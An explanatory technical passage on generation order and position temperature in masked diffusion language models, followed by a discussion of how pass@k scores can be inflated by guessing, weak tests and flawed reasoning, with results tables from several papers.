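Sudoku is the best-known case for free order. A left-to-right solver has to fill the first empty cell first, even when the clues that determine it are at the bottom of the grid. Kim, Shah and colleagues (*Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, 2025) trained small models on Sudoku and on Zebra puzzles, in which a list of clues determines who lives in which house. They then changed only the rule the diffusion models used to choose the next position. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. The harder Sudokus require strategies absent from the training puzzles.

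| Model and order | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, random order | 6.9 | 3.6 | 76.9 |
| Diffusion, highest probability first | 18.5 | 9.4 | 98.5 |
| Diffusion, largest margin first | 89.5 | 49.9 | 98.3 |
| Autoregressive, not taught an order | 9.7 | – | 80.3 |
| Autoregressive, taught the solving order | 87.2 | 32.6 | 91.2 |

The diffusion models had 6 million parameters for Sudoku and 19 million for the Zebra puzzles, compared with 42 million for the autoregressive models. The diffusion models used their own predictions to choose a good order, whereas the best autoregressive model had to learn one from examples.

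Free order alone improved Sudoku results only slightly. Almost all of the improvement came from replacing the highest-probability rule with the margin rule. Kim, Shah and colleagues explain that a Sudoku cell often has two candidates with nearly equal probabilities. The highest-probability rule may still fill such a cell early, but the margin rule leaves it for later because the gap between the two probabilities is small.

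When the model waits to fill a position, the tokens it writes first narrow the options there. This helps in Sudoku because a puzzle has only one solution, so each correct entry narrows the options in other cells towards the right digit. It can be harmful at a fork in a word problem, where several approaches may be possible, because the text written first may leave only one that the model can't complete. The puzzle scores also measure single answers, so variety doesn't improve them.

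Ordinary text also has a strong left-to-right structure. Kim, Shah and colleagues measured how well a masked diffusion model predicted such text in different orders. Its loss was 3.17 from left to right and 3.25 in random order (lower is better).

Free order also helps when a prompt asks for the answer before the reasoning. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, LLaDA still scored about 55% on GSM8K with such prompts, while Qwen2.5-7B scored about 23%. The two models differ in other ways too, so generation order may not account for the whole gap.

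The protection also depends on the answer looking harder to the model than the reasoning does. For sums of the form X + Y − Z, LLaDA filled in the answer after about 13 passes, and its accuracy levelled off at around 55%. The advantage also weakened when the answer had more positions to fill.

### How far the results reach

The comparisons on mathematics and code use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the main comparisons limit answers to 256 tokens. With blocks of 32 tokens, the sampler can put off a fork only until it has written the rest of that block. Longer answers contain more forks, and larger blocks let the sampler write more text before it returns to each one, so either could considerably change the gap between free order and left-to-right order. Models that can revise earlier tokens might also recover from a poor order.

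How a model was trained also matters. *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (Hou and Kwok, 2026) compared LLaDA with SDAR, an 8-billion-parameter block diffusion model. During training, a block diffusion model sees all earlier blocks in full and has masks only in the current one. SDAR also started out as a left-to-right model. On single attempts at HumanEval, left-to-right order was the best choice for SDAR, 1.9 points ahead of the strongest free-order rule, but the worst for LLaDA, 4.2 points behind.

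Hou and Kwok calculated how often training produces the exact masking pattern of left-to-right generation, in which all tokens before a position are visible and the rest are masked. For a model like LLaDA, the probability halfway through a 1,024-token text is about $10^{-310}$. For a block diffusion model with blocks of 32 tokens, it is about 3% at the start of a block and about $10^{-11}$ in the middle.

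LLaDA was therefore almost never trained on the exact task of left-to-right generation, which may partly explain why it does worse in that order on a single attempt. Many recent diffusion models use block diffusion, and if they behave like SDAR, free order may lose its advantage at pass@1 as well.

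## Varying the order with a temperature of its own

Raising the token temperature of a diffusion model can change its generation order only indirectly, by changing the token probabilities. Olausson and colleagues added a separate setting, position temperature, that randomizes the choice of the next position while the token temperature still controls which token goes there. With this setting, LLaDA solved about as many problems in 64 attempts as when generating left to right. However, position temperature also weakens the filter on unusual tokens, so the gain may not come from the order alone.

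### Two tempered rules

Like low-confidence remasking, both of their rules use the network's original probability for the token drawn at position $i$ as that position's confidence, $c_i$. Tempered low-confidence remasking draws the next position at random, with probability

$$P(i \text{ is next}) = \frac{c_i^{1/T_{\text{pos}}}}{\sum_j c_j^{1/T_{\text{pos}}}}$$

where the sum covers all positions still masked. As the position temperature $T_{\text{pos}}$ approaches 0, the sampler always picks the most confident position, as in ordinary low-confidence remasking. As it approaches infinity, every position becomes equally likely, as in random remasking.

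Suppose an answer has a fork token near the start with a confidence of 0.3 and a later word with a confidence of 0.9. The odds that the sampler fills the later word first are $3^{1/T_{\text{pos}}}$ to 1. The probability of this is 0.99998 at a position temperature of 0.1, 0.75 at 1, and 0.63 at 2.

The other rule, tempered confidence thresholding, can keep many tokens in one pass. It decides separately for each position, and keeps the drawn token with probability

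$$P(\text{keep } i) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c_i - \lambda}{T_{\text{pos}}}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the threshold. At a position temperature near 0, the sampler keeps exactly the tokens above the threshold. At a very high one, it keeps each token with a probability of one half, whatever its confidence. With the settings that Olausson and colleagues used, $\lambda = 0.6$ and $T_{\text{pos}} = 0.1$, the later word has a 95% chance of being kept in a given pass and the fork has a 5% chance. If the fork's confidence stayed at 0.3, it would have a 38% chance of being filled within ten passes, whereas a strict threshold would never let it through.

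The same position temperature has different effects in the two formulas. When it is 1, tempered low-confidence remasking still favours the later word by three to one, but the threshold rule gives the two words nearly even chances, 57% and 43%.

Models for other media used random position choices earlier. *VampNet* (2023), a masked model that generates music, adds random Gumbel noise, multiplied by a temperature, to the logarithm of each confidence and keeps the positions with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing positions in proportion to $c_i^{1/T_{\text{pos}}}$, except that VampNet lowers the temperature to zero over the run. *Plug-and-Play Context Feature Reuse for Efficient Masked Generation* (2025) uses the same method and calls the temperature "choice temperature". The best values differ between media. VampNet's music improved at starting temperatures above 6, whereas a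 position temperature of 2 made LLaDA's code worse.

### The effect on unusual tokens

Because the sampler still draws tokens before it chooses a position, position temperature affects which tokens it keeps. In the earlier example of positions A and B, low-confidence remasking cut the share of answers with A's rare token from 10% to 1% at a token temperature of 1. With a position temperature of 1, the share is 5.8%, because drawing the rare token still makes A less likely to be filled next but no longer rules it out.

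When many positions compete, the remaining filter acts roughly like a lower token temperature. The sampler draws a token with probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, then keeps it with a chance roughly proportional to $p^{1/T_{\text{pos}}}$. The kept tokens therefore follow an effective temperature given by

$$\frac{1}{T_{\text{eff}}} \approx \frac{1}{T} + \frac{1}{T_{\text{pos}}}$$

At a token temperature of 0.8 and a position temperature of 1, the effective temperature is about 0.44. If the position temperature is zero, the effective temperature is also zero, which is consistent with the nearly greedy tokens that Jeon and colleagues measured under low-confidence remasking. If the position temperature is infinite, the effective temperature equals the token temperature and the filter has no effect. The approximation fails near the end of a block, where few positions are left to choose from.

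This may explain why the tempered rule still works well at high token temperatures. On HumanEval, Olausson and colleagues found that left-to-right generation got much worse above a token temperature of 1, while the results of tempered low-confidence remasking depended least on token temperature. By the formula, raising the token temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 raises the effective temperature only from about 0.38 to 0.55.

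### A theorem about forks

Olausson and colleagues designed the rules to reduce entropy degradation. They prove that, for a sampler that fills one position per pass, a large enough increase in position temperature preserves more of the uncertainty at a fork. The proof assumes that the model's confidence stays higher at every anchor (a position whose token helps determine the token at the fork) than at the fork while both are masked. It also assumes that filling each anchor $a$ lowers the fork's entropy by a fixed amount $\eta_a$.

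If $H_0$ is the fork's entropy before the sampler fills any anchors, its expected entropy at the moment the sampler fills it is

$$\bar{H} = H_0 - \sum_a \eta_a\, P(a \text{ before the fork})$$

Suppose the fork starts with an entropy of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.3, and two anchors each have a confidence of 0.9. Filling either anchor lowers the fork's entropy by 0.4. Low-confidence remasking always fills both anchors first, which lowers the fork's entropy to 0.2. At a position temperature of 1, each anchor has a 0.75 probability of being filled before the fork, so the fork's expected entropy when it is filled is 0.4. This rises to 0.49 at a temperature of 2 and 0.6 with a fully random order. Left-to-right generation leaves the entropy at 1.0 if both anchors come after the fork in the text, but lowers it to 0.2 if both come before it.

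In this example the confidences never change, so any increase in position temperature helps. In real generation they change from pass to pass, so Proposition 1 in the paper guarantees a gain only if the position temperature rises by more than a factor of $\Delta/\delta$, where $\Delta$ and $\delta$ are the largest and smallest values of $\ln(c_{\text{anchor}}/c_{\text{fork}})$ that can occur. If the anchors are sometimes 3 times as confident as the fork and sometimes only 1.5 times, the factor is 2.7. Smaller increases may also help, but the proposition doesn't cover them. Any position temperature above zero gives more entropy at the fork than ordinary low-confidence remasking.

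More uncertainty at a fork doesn't necessarily make the answers more varied. To connect the two, Olausson and colleagues assume that a token that determines the outcome in the data also determines it in the model's own output, under any remasking rule. Their result also requires the gain in entropy to exceed a margin, which includes the gap between how much the fork token varies across finished answers and how uncertain the network was, on average, when the sampler filled it. If the network's predictions are perfectly consistent, the token temperature is 1, and the order doesn't depend on the drawn tokens, the margin is always at least as large as the gain, so the result never applies.

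Olausson and colleagues tested their assumption that each anchor lowers the entropy by a fixed amount. They generated answers to 100 prompts per benchmark from left to right and treated the 1% of positions with the highest entropy as possible forks. For each fork, they kept the text to its left, filled in the rest with low-confidence remasking, and recorded the fork's entropy until the sampler reached it. The entropy fell at almost every fork, and for a typical fork a straight line explained about 70% of the variation. More context usually makes any uncertain word easier to predict, so the fall is weak evidence for special anchor positions, but the roughly straight line is better support for the formula.

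They also checked whether these positions change the outcome by setting each one to its five most likely tokens in turn and completing the answer without randomness. On MATH-500, 79% of the positions led to at least two valid answers with different meanings, compared with 44% on GSM8K. Many high-entropy words therefore aren't forks in the theorem's sense. Neither experiment tests whether the model preserves the forks in the data under every remasking rule.

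### Results with repeated attempts

For the main comparison, Olausson and colleagues drew 64 attempts per problem at a token temperature of 0.8, generating each one in blocks of 32 tokens. They fixed the position temperature at 1 instead of tuning it for each test. The table shows LLaDA's results on HumanEval in percent, with 95% intervals.

| Rule | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
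| Low-confidence | 41.8 ± 6.8 | 57.5 ± 6.8 | 62.4 ± 6.8 | 70.7 ± 7.0 |
| Left to right | 26.8 ± 4.6 | 56.3 ± 6.3 | 64.0 ± 6.5 | 76.8 ± 6.4 |
| Tempered low-confidence | 25.9 ± 4.7 | 55.4 ± 6.3 | 63.7 ± 6.5 | 76.2 ± 6.7 |
| Random | 11.5 ± 2.9 | 35.0 ± 5.9 | 43.9 ± 6.5 | 61.6 ± 7.3 |

Tempering lowered single-attempt accuracy by 16 points and raised pass@64 by 5.5 points, bringing both scores close to those of left-to-right order. With eight attempts, tempering was still slightly behind low-confidence remasking, so on this test its benefit appeared only with more attempts.

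The intervals for pass@64 overlap widely. The tempered rule solved 125 of the 164 problems and low-confidence remasking solved 116. The evidence is stronger on MBPP, where the intervals don't overlap. The next table gives pass@64 for all the tests, in percent.

| Model and test | Low-confidence | Left to right | Tempered low-confidence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 98.0 ± 1.5 | 99.0 ± 1.2 | 99.0 ± 1.2 | 99.3 ± 0.8 |
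| LLaDA, MATH-500 | 73.4 ± 3.9 | 77.0 ± 3.8 | 75.2 ± 3.8 | 74.6 ± 3.8 |
| LLaDA, MBPP | 67.4 ± 4.1 | 76.8 ± 3.7 | 76.6 ± 3.7 | 67.2 ± 4.1 |
| Dream, GSM8K | 97.7 ± 1.8 | 99.7 ± 0.5 | 99.3 ± 0.8 | 98.3 ± 1.5 |
| Dream, MATH-500 | 81.8 ± 3.5 | 81.4 ± 3.4 | 82.2 ± 3.3 | 75.4 ± 3.8 |
| Dream, HumanEval | 87.2 ± 5.2 | 92.7 ± 4.0 | 87.2 ± 5.2 | 74.4 ± 6.7 |
| Dream, MBPP | 80.4 ± 3.6 | 87.6 ± 2.9 | 87.8 ± 2.9 | 78.2 ± 3.7 |

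In Olausson and colleagues' figures, low-confidence remasking does worse than left-to-right order for both models on all four benchmarks, except for Dream on MATH-500, where the two scores are level. They write that it does worse in every case. On HumanEval with 64 attempts, tempering did not improve Dream's score, which stayed 5.5 points below left-to-right order.

On HumanEval, the gap between LLaDA's free order and left-to-right order is 6 points here, compared with 16 in the experiments by Ni and colleagues, who used 128 attempts and a token temperature of 0.6. The different temperatures probably explain part of this discrepancy. In Olausson and colleagues' sweep, left-to-right order had its best pass@64 at 0.6, and low-confidence remasking did poorly at low token temperatures. The tempered rule matched or beat the better of these two methods at every token temperature they tried.

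They varied the position temperature only for LLaDA on HumanEval. At 0.1, results stayed close to those of low-confidence remasking, as the worked example suggests. Temperatures of 0.5 and 1 gave the best results with many attempts, and at 2 quality dropped towards that of random order.

The rule was less effective in models with less diffusion training. On MBPP, it trailed left-to-right order in LLaDA-2-mini, which was trained on fewer than 200 billion tokens, and trailed it by more in a small version of SDAR, which was trained on 50 billion. LLaDA had 2.3 trillion and Dream about 580 billion. Olausson and colleagues suggest that tempering makes the order more random, so it can only work if the model writes well in random order. LLaDA's random-order score on MBPP caught up with low-confidence remasking by 64 attempts, but SDAR's remained far behind. The models also differ in size and architecture,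 so the comparison can't show that the amount of training is the cause.

### Results at equal cost

Tempered low-confidence remasking keeps a fixed number of tokens per forward pass, so it doesn't reduce the number of passes per attempt. The threshold version does reduce it, needing about 62 passes per attempt for LLaDA on HumanEval, compared with 241 for left-to-right order. Its pass@32 was lower, at 62.7% against 71.3%, but the saved passes can be used for more attempts. The table compares pass rates at roughly 4,000 forward passes per problem, with the number of attempts in brackets.

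| Model and test | Left to right | Plain threshold | Tempered threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 64.6 ± 6.2 (16) | 64.2 ± 7.2 (64) | 69.2 ± 6.5 (64) |
| LLaDA, MATH-500 | 64.0 ± 3.6 (16) | 70.6 ± 3.9 (64) | 73.5 ± 3.7 (64) |
| LLaDA, MBPP | 71.6 ± 3.5 (32) | 66.8 ± 4.1 (96) | 75.4 ± 3.8 (96) |
| Dream, HumanEval | 89.5 ± 4.2 (32) | 86.0 ± 5.2 (96) | 89.0 ± 4.6 (96) |

Most of the reduction in passes comes from the threshold itself, since the plain version also needs only 69 passes per attempt for LLaDA on HumanEval. Position temperature adds variety, which matters more with many attempts. The plain threshold beats left-to-right order by more than 6 points on MATH-500 but falls behind it on MBPP, where only the tempered version comes out ahead. For Dream on HumanEval, the tempered threshold is no better than left-to-right order with this much compute.

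Olausson and colleagues counted passes in a way that slightly favours left-to-right order. They stopped counting at the end-of-text token for left-to-right order, but for the threshold rules they counted until the sampler had filled all 256 positions. The plain threshold might also do better with tuning, as it did in the *Fork-dLLM* experiments.

Variety is less useful when someone has to pick one answer without knowing which attempts are correct. On GSM8K and MATH-500, Olausson and colleagues took the most common answer among LLaDA's attempts. The tempered threshold did better than left-to-right order with few passes but levelled off at a lower accuracy, because its wrong answers were more varied and the correct answer was less often the most common. When a separate reward model chose the answer, the tempered threshold gave higher accuracy for the same number of passes.

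### Other ways to add variety

Position temperature leaves each attempt independent of the others. In *Free Lunch for Pass@k?*, Lamont, Walder and colleagues (2026) instead generate a batch of attempts together and adjust the token scores of each to move it away from the earlier ones. With 16 attempts at a temperature of 1, this raised LLaDA's HumanEval score from 42.7% to 51.3% and took about 4% longer. The baseline is low partly because they limited answers to 64 tokens and filled in about two tokens per pass. The standard pass@k estimator doesn't apply to attempts that depend on one another, so they counted the problems solved by whole batches of 16 and averaged over eight runs.

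*Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea at single positions, lowering a token's score according to how strongly the other attempts have committed to it. On GSM8K, the method scored higher than ordinary repeated sampling with a majority vote, by 2.1 points when generating in blocks of 32 and by 14.5 points without blocks, where ordinary attempts duplicated one another more.

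*Denoising Time Matters* (2026) varies the prompt instead. It adds noise to the network's internal representation of the prompt during the early passes, then removes it so that the later passes can work out the details. On HumanEval+, pass@5 rose from 52.4% to 56.7%, or seven more problems, with little change in average accuracy. On problems that every tested method could solve repeatedly, the share of pairs of correct programs that were identical apart from superficial differences fell from 58% to 46%, so the added variety included different program structures.

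*Improving Diffusion Language Model Decoding through Joint Search* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses variety to find a better single answer. The method keeps several partly written answers, branches each into different orders and tokens, and discards the least promising branches after each block. To score a branch, it masks the new block again and measures the probability the network assigns to the tokens that were there.

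They also ran the search strictly from left to right with the same kind of scoring, which gives some indication of how much the choice of order helps. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number with arithmetic, LLaDA's average accuracy over four answer lengths was 28.4% with the full search and 21.2% from left to right. On HumanEval, the figures were 27.4% and 27.3%, so searching over orders added almost nothing for code.

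### Attributing a gain to order

A higher position temperature could raise pass@k because the sampler rejects fewer unusual tokens, because the generation orders are better on average, or because they differ more between attempts. Olausson and colleagues' experiments don't separate these effects. Position-first sampling performed about as well as left-to-right generation without any position temperature, so rejecting fewer unusual tokens could account for much of the gain.

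An evaluator can remove the filter by combining the two ideas. The sampler would first choose a position at random with probability proportional to $m_i^{1/T_{\text{pos}}}$, where $m_i$ is the highest token probability at that position, then draw a token there and keep it. If it computes $m_i$ before applying the token temperature or top-p, those two settings can affect the order only through the tokens already written. Changing the position temperature would then directly change only the order. At a token temperature of 1, a network with perfectly consistent predictions would produce the same distribution of answers at any position temperature, so any gain from changing the position temperature would have to come from inconsistencies in the network's predictions.

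The evaluator should check the code as well as the paper's description. Jeon and colleagues found several projects that are described as choosing a position first but whose released code draws tokens first. A test with greedy decoding won't reveal the mismatch, because the two procedures give identical results at a token temperature of zero.

To see what order can contribute by itself, one can set the token temperature to zero and raise only the position temperature, so that all the variety between attempts comes from the order. Frković, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested such a sampler in *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, using a trained component that randomly selects which positions to fill. Left-to-right generation at a positive token temperature is the opposite case, with a fixed order and random tokens.

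The other settings should stay the same across these runs, including block size, answer length, the number of tokens kept per pass and any mechanism for revising tokens. Frković and colleagues found that a method for re-masking doubtful tokens improved pass@1 under random sampling but made the attempts more alike.

A small change in temperature can matter more than the choice of remasking strategy. In *CaRE Compute-aware Remasking Evaluation Protocol for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), raising LLaDA's unmasking temperature from 0 to 0.1 increased a score for similarity to human text from 0.66 to 0.98. At 128 and 256 passes, this increase was larger than the gap between any two remasking strategies at the same temperature. Results for pass@k also vary widely between papers. Shen and colleagues report that low-confidence remasking solved about 40% of MATH-500 in 256 attempts, while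 Olausson and colleagues' LLaDA solved 73% in 64. Both groups used LLaDA models, so sampler settings probably account for much of the difference.

Holding the token temperature fixed isolates the effect of order at that temperature, but the temperature chosen may favour one order over another. The evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison at several token temperatures. The evaluator should also compare the orders with each at its best token temperature, selected on problems that are not used in the comparison.

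The effect of better orders still has to be separated from the effect of more varied ones. An evaluator could record the generation orders from a set of runs on each problem, then make new attempts that follow those orders but sample new tokens. All attempts at a problem would follow the same recorded order in one condition and different recorded orders in the other. Repeating the shared-order condition with many recorded orders would give both conditions the same average pass@1, even if some orders suit the new text poorly. Any difference in pass@k would then come from varying the order between attempts.

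## Checking whether the extra solved problems show ability

Even if a higher temperature or a different generation order does raise pass@k, some of the extra solved problems may be lucky guesses or wrong solutions that the checker accepted. Others may have real solutions that appear too rarely to be useful. Most research on these possibilities used left-to-right models, but the checks for them need only finished answers, so they also work for diffusion models.

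### Guessing

If a sampler has any chance of producing a correct answer, pass@k approaches 100% as $k$ grows. A score at a large $k$ therefore means little unless it is compared with the score that guessing would get at the same $k$. For example, if each guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, 1,024 attempts will include at least one correct answer 64% of the time.

The guessing baseline depends on how many answers are possible. For a guesser that picks among them evenly, it is:

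| Possible answers | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (multiple choice) | 25% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 29% | 99% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 12% | 64% |

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) found a case like the second row in *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries*. Their set of probability problems had only 30 different answers, and an untrained base model solved every problem within 8,192 attempts. The third row fits AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

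Uniform guessing gives too low a baseline, because a model guesses plausible numbers more often than implausible ones. A higher temperature can also raise pass@k through guessing alone. Suppose a model has no idea how to solve a problem and always gives the wrong answer, 12, at a low temperature, so its pass@64 is 0. At a high temperature, it might spread its answers evenly over twenty plausible numbers, including the right one. Its pass@64 would then rise to 96% without any gain in understanding.

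In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested which AIME 2024 problems a model could guess. They told Qwen2.5-7B to answer without any reasoning, and sampled repeatedly. If it was right occasionally but less than 5% of the time, they treated the problem as guessable and removed it. They kept problems that the model often answered correctly, reasoning that these were probably easy. This left 18 of the 30 problems. The filter is rough, since a model might also work out part of a problem without writing anything down.

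Multiple-choice tests are the worst case, and *INFUSER* (2026) leaves them out of its pass@k comparison for this reason. Single-attempt accuracy on such a test can at least be corrected for guessing. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) assumes that a model knows the answers to a fraction $K$ of the problems and guesses evenly on the rest. With a chance rate of $c$, its accuracy is $a = K + (1-K)c$, so

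$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

If a model picks at random among four options whenever it can't solve a question, a score of 40% means that it solved only 20% of the questions and got another 20% right by chance.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Guessing is a much smaller problem for code, but a wrong program can pass if the tests miss its mistake. The chance of this also grows with $k$. If 2% of the attempts at a problem are wrong programs that pass, ten attempts have an 18% chance of including one, and 128 attempts have a 92% chance.

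Comparing HumanEval scores with those on the stricter HumanEval+ shows how much this matters. The table converts DiffuCoder's scores from Gong and colleagues' temperature sweep to the number of problems solved out of 164. It covers one attempt at a temperature of 0.2 and ten attempts at a higher temperature (1.0 for the base model and 1.2 for the instruction-tuned one).

| Model and tests | One attempt | Ten attempts | Gain |
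|---|---|---|---|
| Base, HumanEval | 110 | 144 | 34 |
| Base, HumanEval+ | 99 | 131 | 32 |
| Instruction-tuned, HumanEval | 118 | 141 | 23 |
| Instruction-tuned, HumanEval+ | 107 | 133 | 26 |

The stricter tests lower every score, but the gain from repeated attempts barely changes. Weak tests therefore can't explain DiffuCoder's gain at ten attempts. They are more likely to have affected Ni and colleagues' comparison of free order and left-to-right order, which used up to 1,024 attempts per HumanEval problem. Rescoring the same programs with the HumanEval+ tests would show, without new sampling, whether the gap between the orders holds.

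### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In mathematics, the checker usually compares only the final answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give several examples of flawed reasoning that reached the correct answer. In an AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the model assumed that the rhombus was a square, put its centre in the wrong place, and still got the correct answer of 480. In another problem, the model had to count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a twelve-sided polygon. It considered only 36 of the 66 lines, counted pairs of lines that don't form rectangles, halved the total, and got the correct answer of 315.

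In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions step by step to find out how common such cases are. The readers rejected a correct answer if its solution skipped an essential step or contained a logical, conceptual or calculation error, but ignored slips that didn't affect the result. They found flawed solutions with correct answers in every model and test they examined. More sampling didn't reduce the problem. Pass@k was affected more than other measures, which makes sense because a single flawed solution with a correct answer is enough to count a problem as solved.

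Reading thousands of solutions by hand is too slow, so Wen and colleagues used a language model to judge them. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, applies the standard pass@k estimator but counts an attempt only if both its answer and its written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are correct. If 20 of 100 attempts have the correct answer but only 2 of those have correct reasoning, pass@10 is about 90% and CoT-Pass@10 is about 19%.

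The judge, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, assessed each solution three times. Wen and colleagues calculated the score three ways, requiring one, two or all three approvals, and checked some of the judge's verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using up to 1,024 attempts. The untrained model caught up on pass@k as $K$ grew, but stayed behind on CoT-Pass@K at every $K$ on AIME 2024 and 2025. The difference was less apparent on MATH-500.

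The metric depends on the judge detecting bad reasoning. If its errors are independent, a judge that wrongly approves a flawed solution 30% of the time would do so in all three readings only 2.7% of the time, but repeated readings don't help if it misses the same flaw every time. Any remaining errors also accumulate with $K$, as they do for weak unit tests.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether judges notice damaged reasoning by editing 720 correct solutions. One edit changed a number in the middle of the reasoning, and another deleted the last quarter of the reasoning but kept the final answer. Three judges, including the one that Wen and colleagues used, approved these solutions about as often as the originals. They approved 93%, 98% and 92% of the solutions with a changed number, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the intact ones.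 Two of the judges approved far fewer solutions only when the final answer was wrong, and they were more lenient if the reasoning had been edited to match the wrong answer. Wen and colleagues' judge approved most of the solutions with wrong answers too.

A single changed number is arguably a harmless slip, like those Wang and colleagues' readers ignored, and is less serious than treating a rhombus as a square. The deleted quarter is harder to excuse. The audit means that a judge's approval is weak evidence of complete reasoning, though it doesn't show that judges would miss a wrong method.

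Taşaltı and colleagues also found that the average gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k fell from 19.7 points for an older generation of models to 4.1 for a current one. Newer models may reason better, or their flaws may be harder for the judge to spot, and the size of the gap doesn't show which.

Judges might also penalize answers for being short. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), the judge approved a base model's solutions to only 5 of 50 hard problems after 192 attempts without extended reasoning, compared with 25 when the model reasoned at length. To check that this wasn't just a preference for long answers, the researchers tested the judge on 150 correct answers to easier problems from each condition and compared its verdicts with those of a second judge. Agreement between the judges would not rule out a bias that both share.

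Rare successes are few enough to check by hand. Yue and colleagues read every correct answer to the GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Of 25 such problems, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On AIME 2024, 5 of 6 did, and one further problem was too ambiguous to classify. The model therefore really solved most of these problems at least once, although six AIME problems are too few for a precise estimate.

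A diffusion model can fill in the final answer before the reasoning is complete. It could then write reasoning to fit a guessed answer, and a judge that mainly checks whether the two agree would approve it. Recording the denoising pass at which the answer tokens were filled would identify the attempts where this could have happened.

### How reliably the model succeeds

A success can be genuine and still too rare to rely on. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@$\tau$, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts:

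$$G(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,p_i \ge \tau\,]$$

Here $p_i$ is the success rate on problem $i$, and $N$ is the number of problems. A model with a 50% success rate on every problem has a Cover@0.8 of 0, whereas one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a Cover@0.8 of 50%. Both have a pass@1 of 50%.

Pass@k is a weighted average of this curve:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

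At $k = 1$, every threshold has the same weight. At $k = 10$, half the weight falls on thresholds below 6.7%, and at $k = 128$, half falls on thresholds below 0.54%. Pass@128 therefore mostly measures how many problems the model solves at least occasionally.

Dragoi and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with different reinforcement learning methods. These are the results, in percent, for four of the methods on two task sets that differed from the training tasks. KL-Cov is designed to keep the model's outputs from becoming too uniform during training.

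| Method | Integration: pass@1 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.8 | OMEGA: pass@1 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| GSPO | 56.1 | 57.7 | 48.0 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| PPO | 57.9 | 60.0 | 55.7 | 18.4 | 22.7 | 13.7 |
| KL-Cov | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |

On the integration problems, GRPO ranks first at a threshold of 0.2 but third at 0.8, where KL-Cov leads by almost 8 points. On OMEGA, a set of mathematics tasks, GRPO ties for second at 0.2 and comes fourth at 0.8. The untrained model solves 15% of the OMEGA problems at least a fifth of the time, but only about 1% of them reliably.

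Cover@$\tau$ needs many attempts per problem. With only ten attempts, a problem with a true success rate of 15% has a 46% chance of two or more successes, which would wrongly count it as meeting the 0.2 threshold. The threshold must also be well above the guess rate to remove guessing. Random guesses on a yes-or-no question are right half the time, so they pass a threshold of 0.2.

Reinforcement learning can build on rare successes, so a low success rate isn't evidence against latent capability. But the rarest successes are weak evidence for it. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems in 1,024 attempts each, and a further-trained version solved 25. The difference came entirely from two problems, one that the original model answered correctly three times and another that it answered correctly once. Guessing at random among 1,000 possible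 answers would be right about once in 1,024 attempts. And if the true success rate is one in 1,024, a second batch of the same size would contain no successes 37% of the time.

For coding agents, which edit files and run commands over many steps, a user normally makes one attempt and needs it to work. Jiang and colleagues propose reliability@k to measure this, but it is ordinary pass@k applied to complete runs. With $k = 5$, an agent that succeeds half the time scores 97%, although it has only a 3% chance of succeeding in all five runs. The average test pass rate can also mislead. In their trial on five real software tasks, an agent's code passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but the agent completed only one task.

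Pass@k also doesn't measure whether a working program is safe to use. Jiang and colleagues checked for safety by counting a run only if the program passed its tests and scored at least 0.80 on a scan for seven risky coding patterns. The extra requirement changed no agent's score in 240 runs by three agents. This is weak evidence that the programs were secure, because each risky pattern lowered the scan score by only 1/7, so a program with one still qualified.

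### Picking out the correct attempt

Pass@k assumes that something can recognize the correct attempt. The checker does this during reinforcement learning, but a user with 64 answers to a new problem has no checker and may have to take the most common answer.

An invented example with two problems shows how more variety can raise pass@k but make this vote worse:

| Problem and sampler | Share of attempts with the correct answer | Share with the most common wrong answer | Likely winner of the vote | Pass@64 |
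|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, less varied | 45% | 30% | Correct | 100% |
| Easier, more varied | 25% | 30% | Wrong | 100% |
| Harder, less varied | 0% | 90% | Wrong | 0% |
| Harder, more varied | 2% | 60% | Wrong | 73% |

The more varied sampler raises average pass@64 from 50% to 86%. But its most common answer is wrong on both problems, and it rarely solves the harder one.

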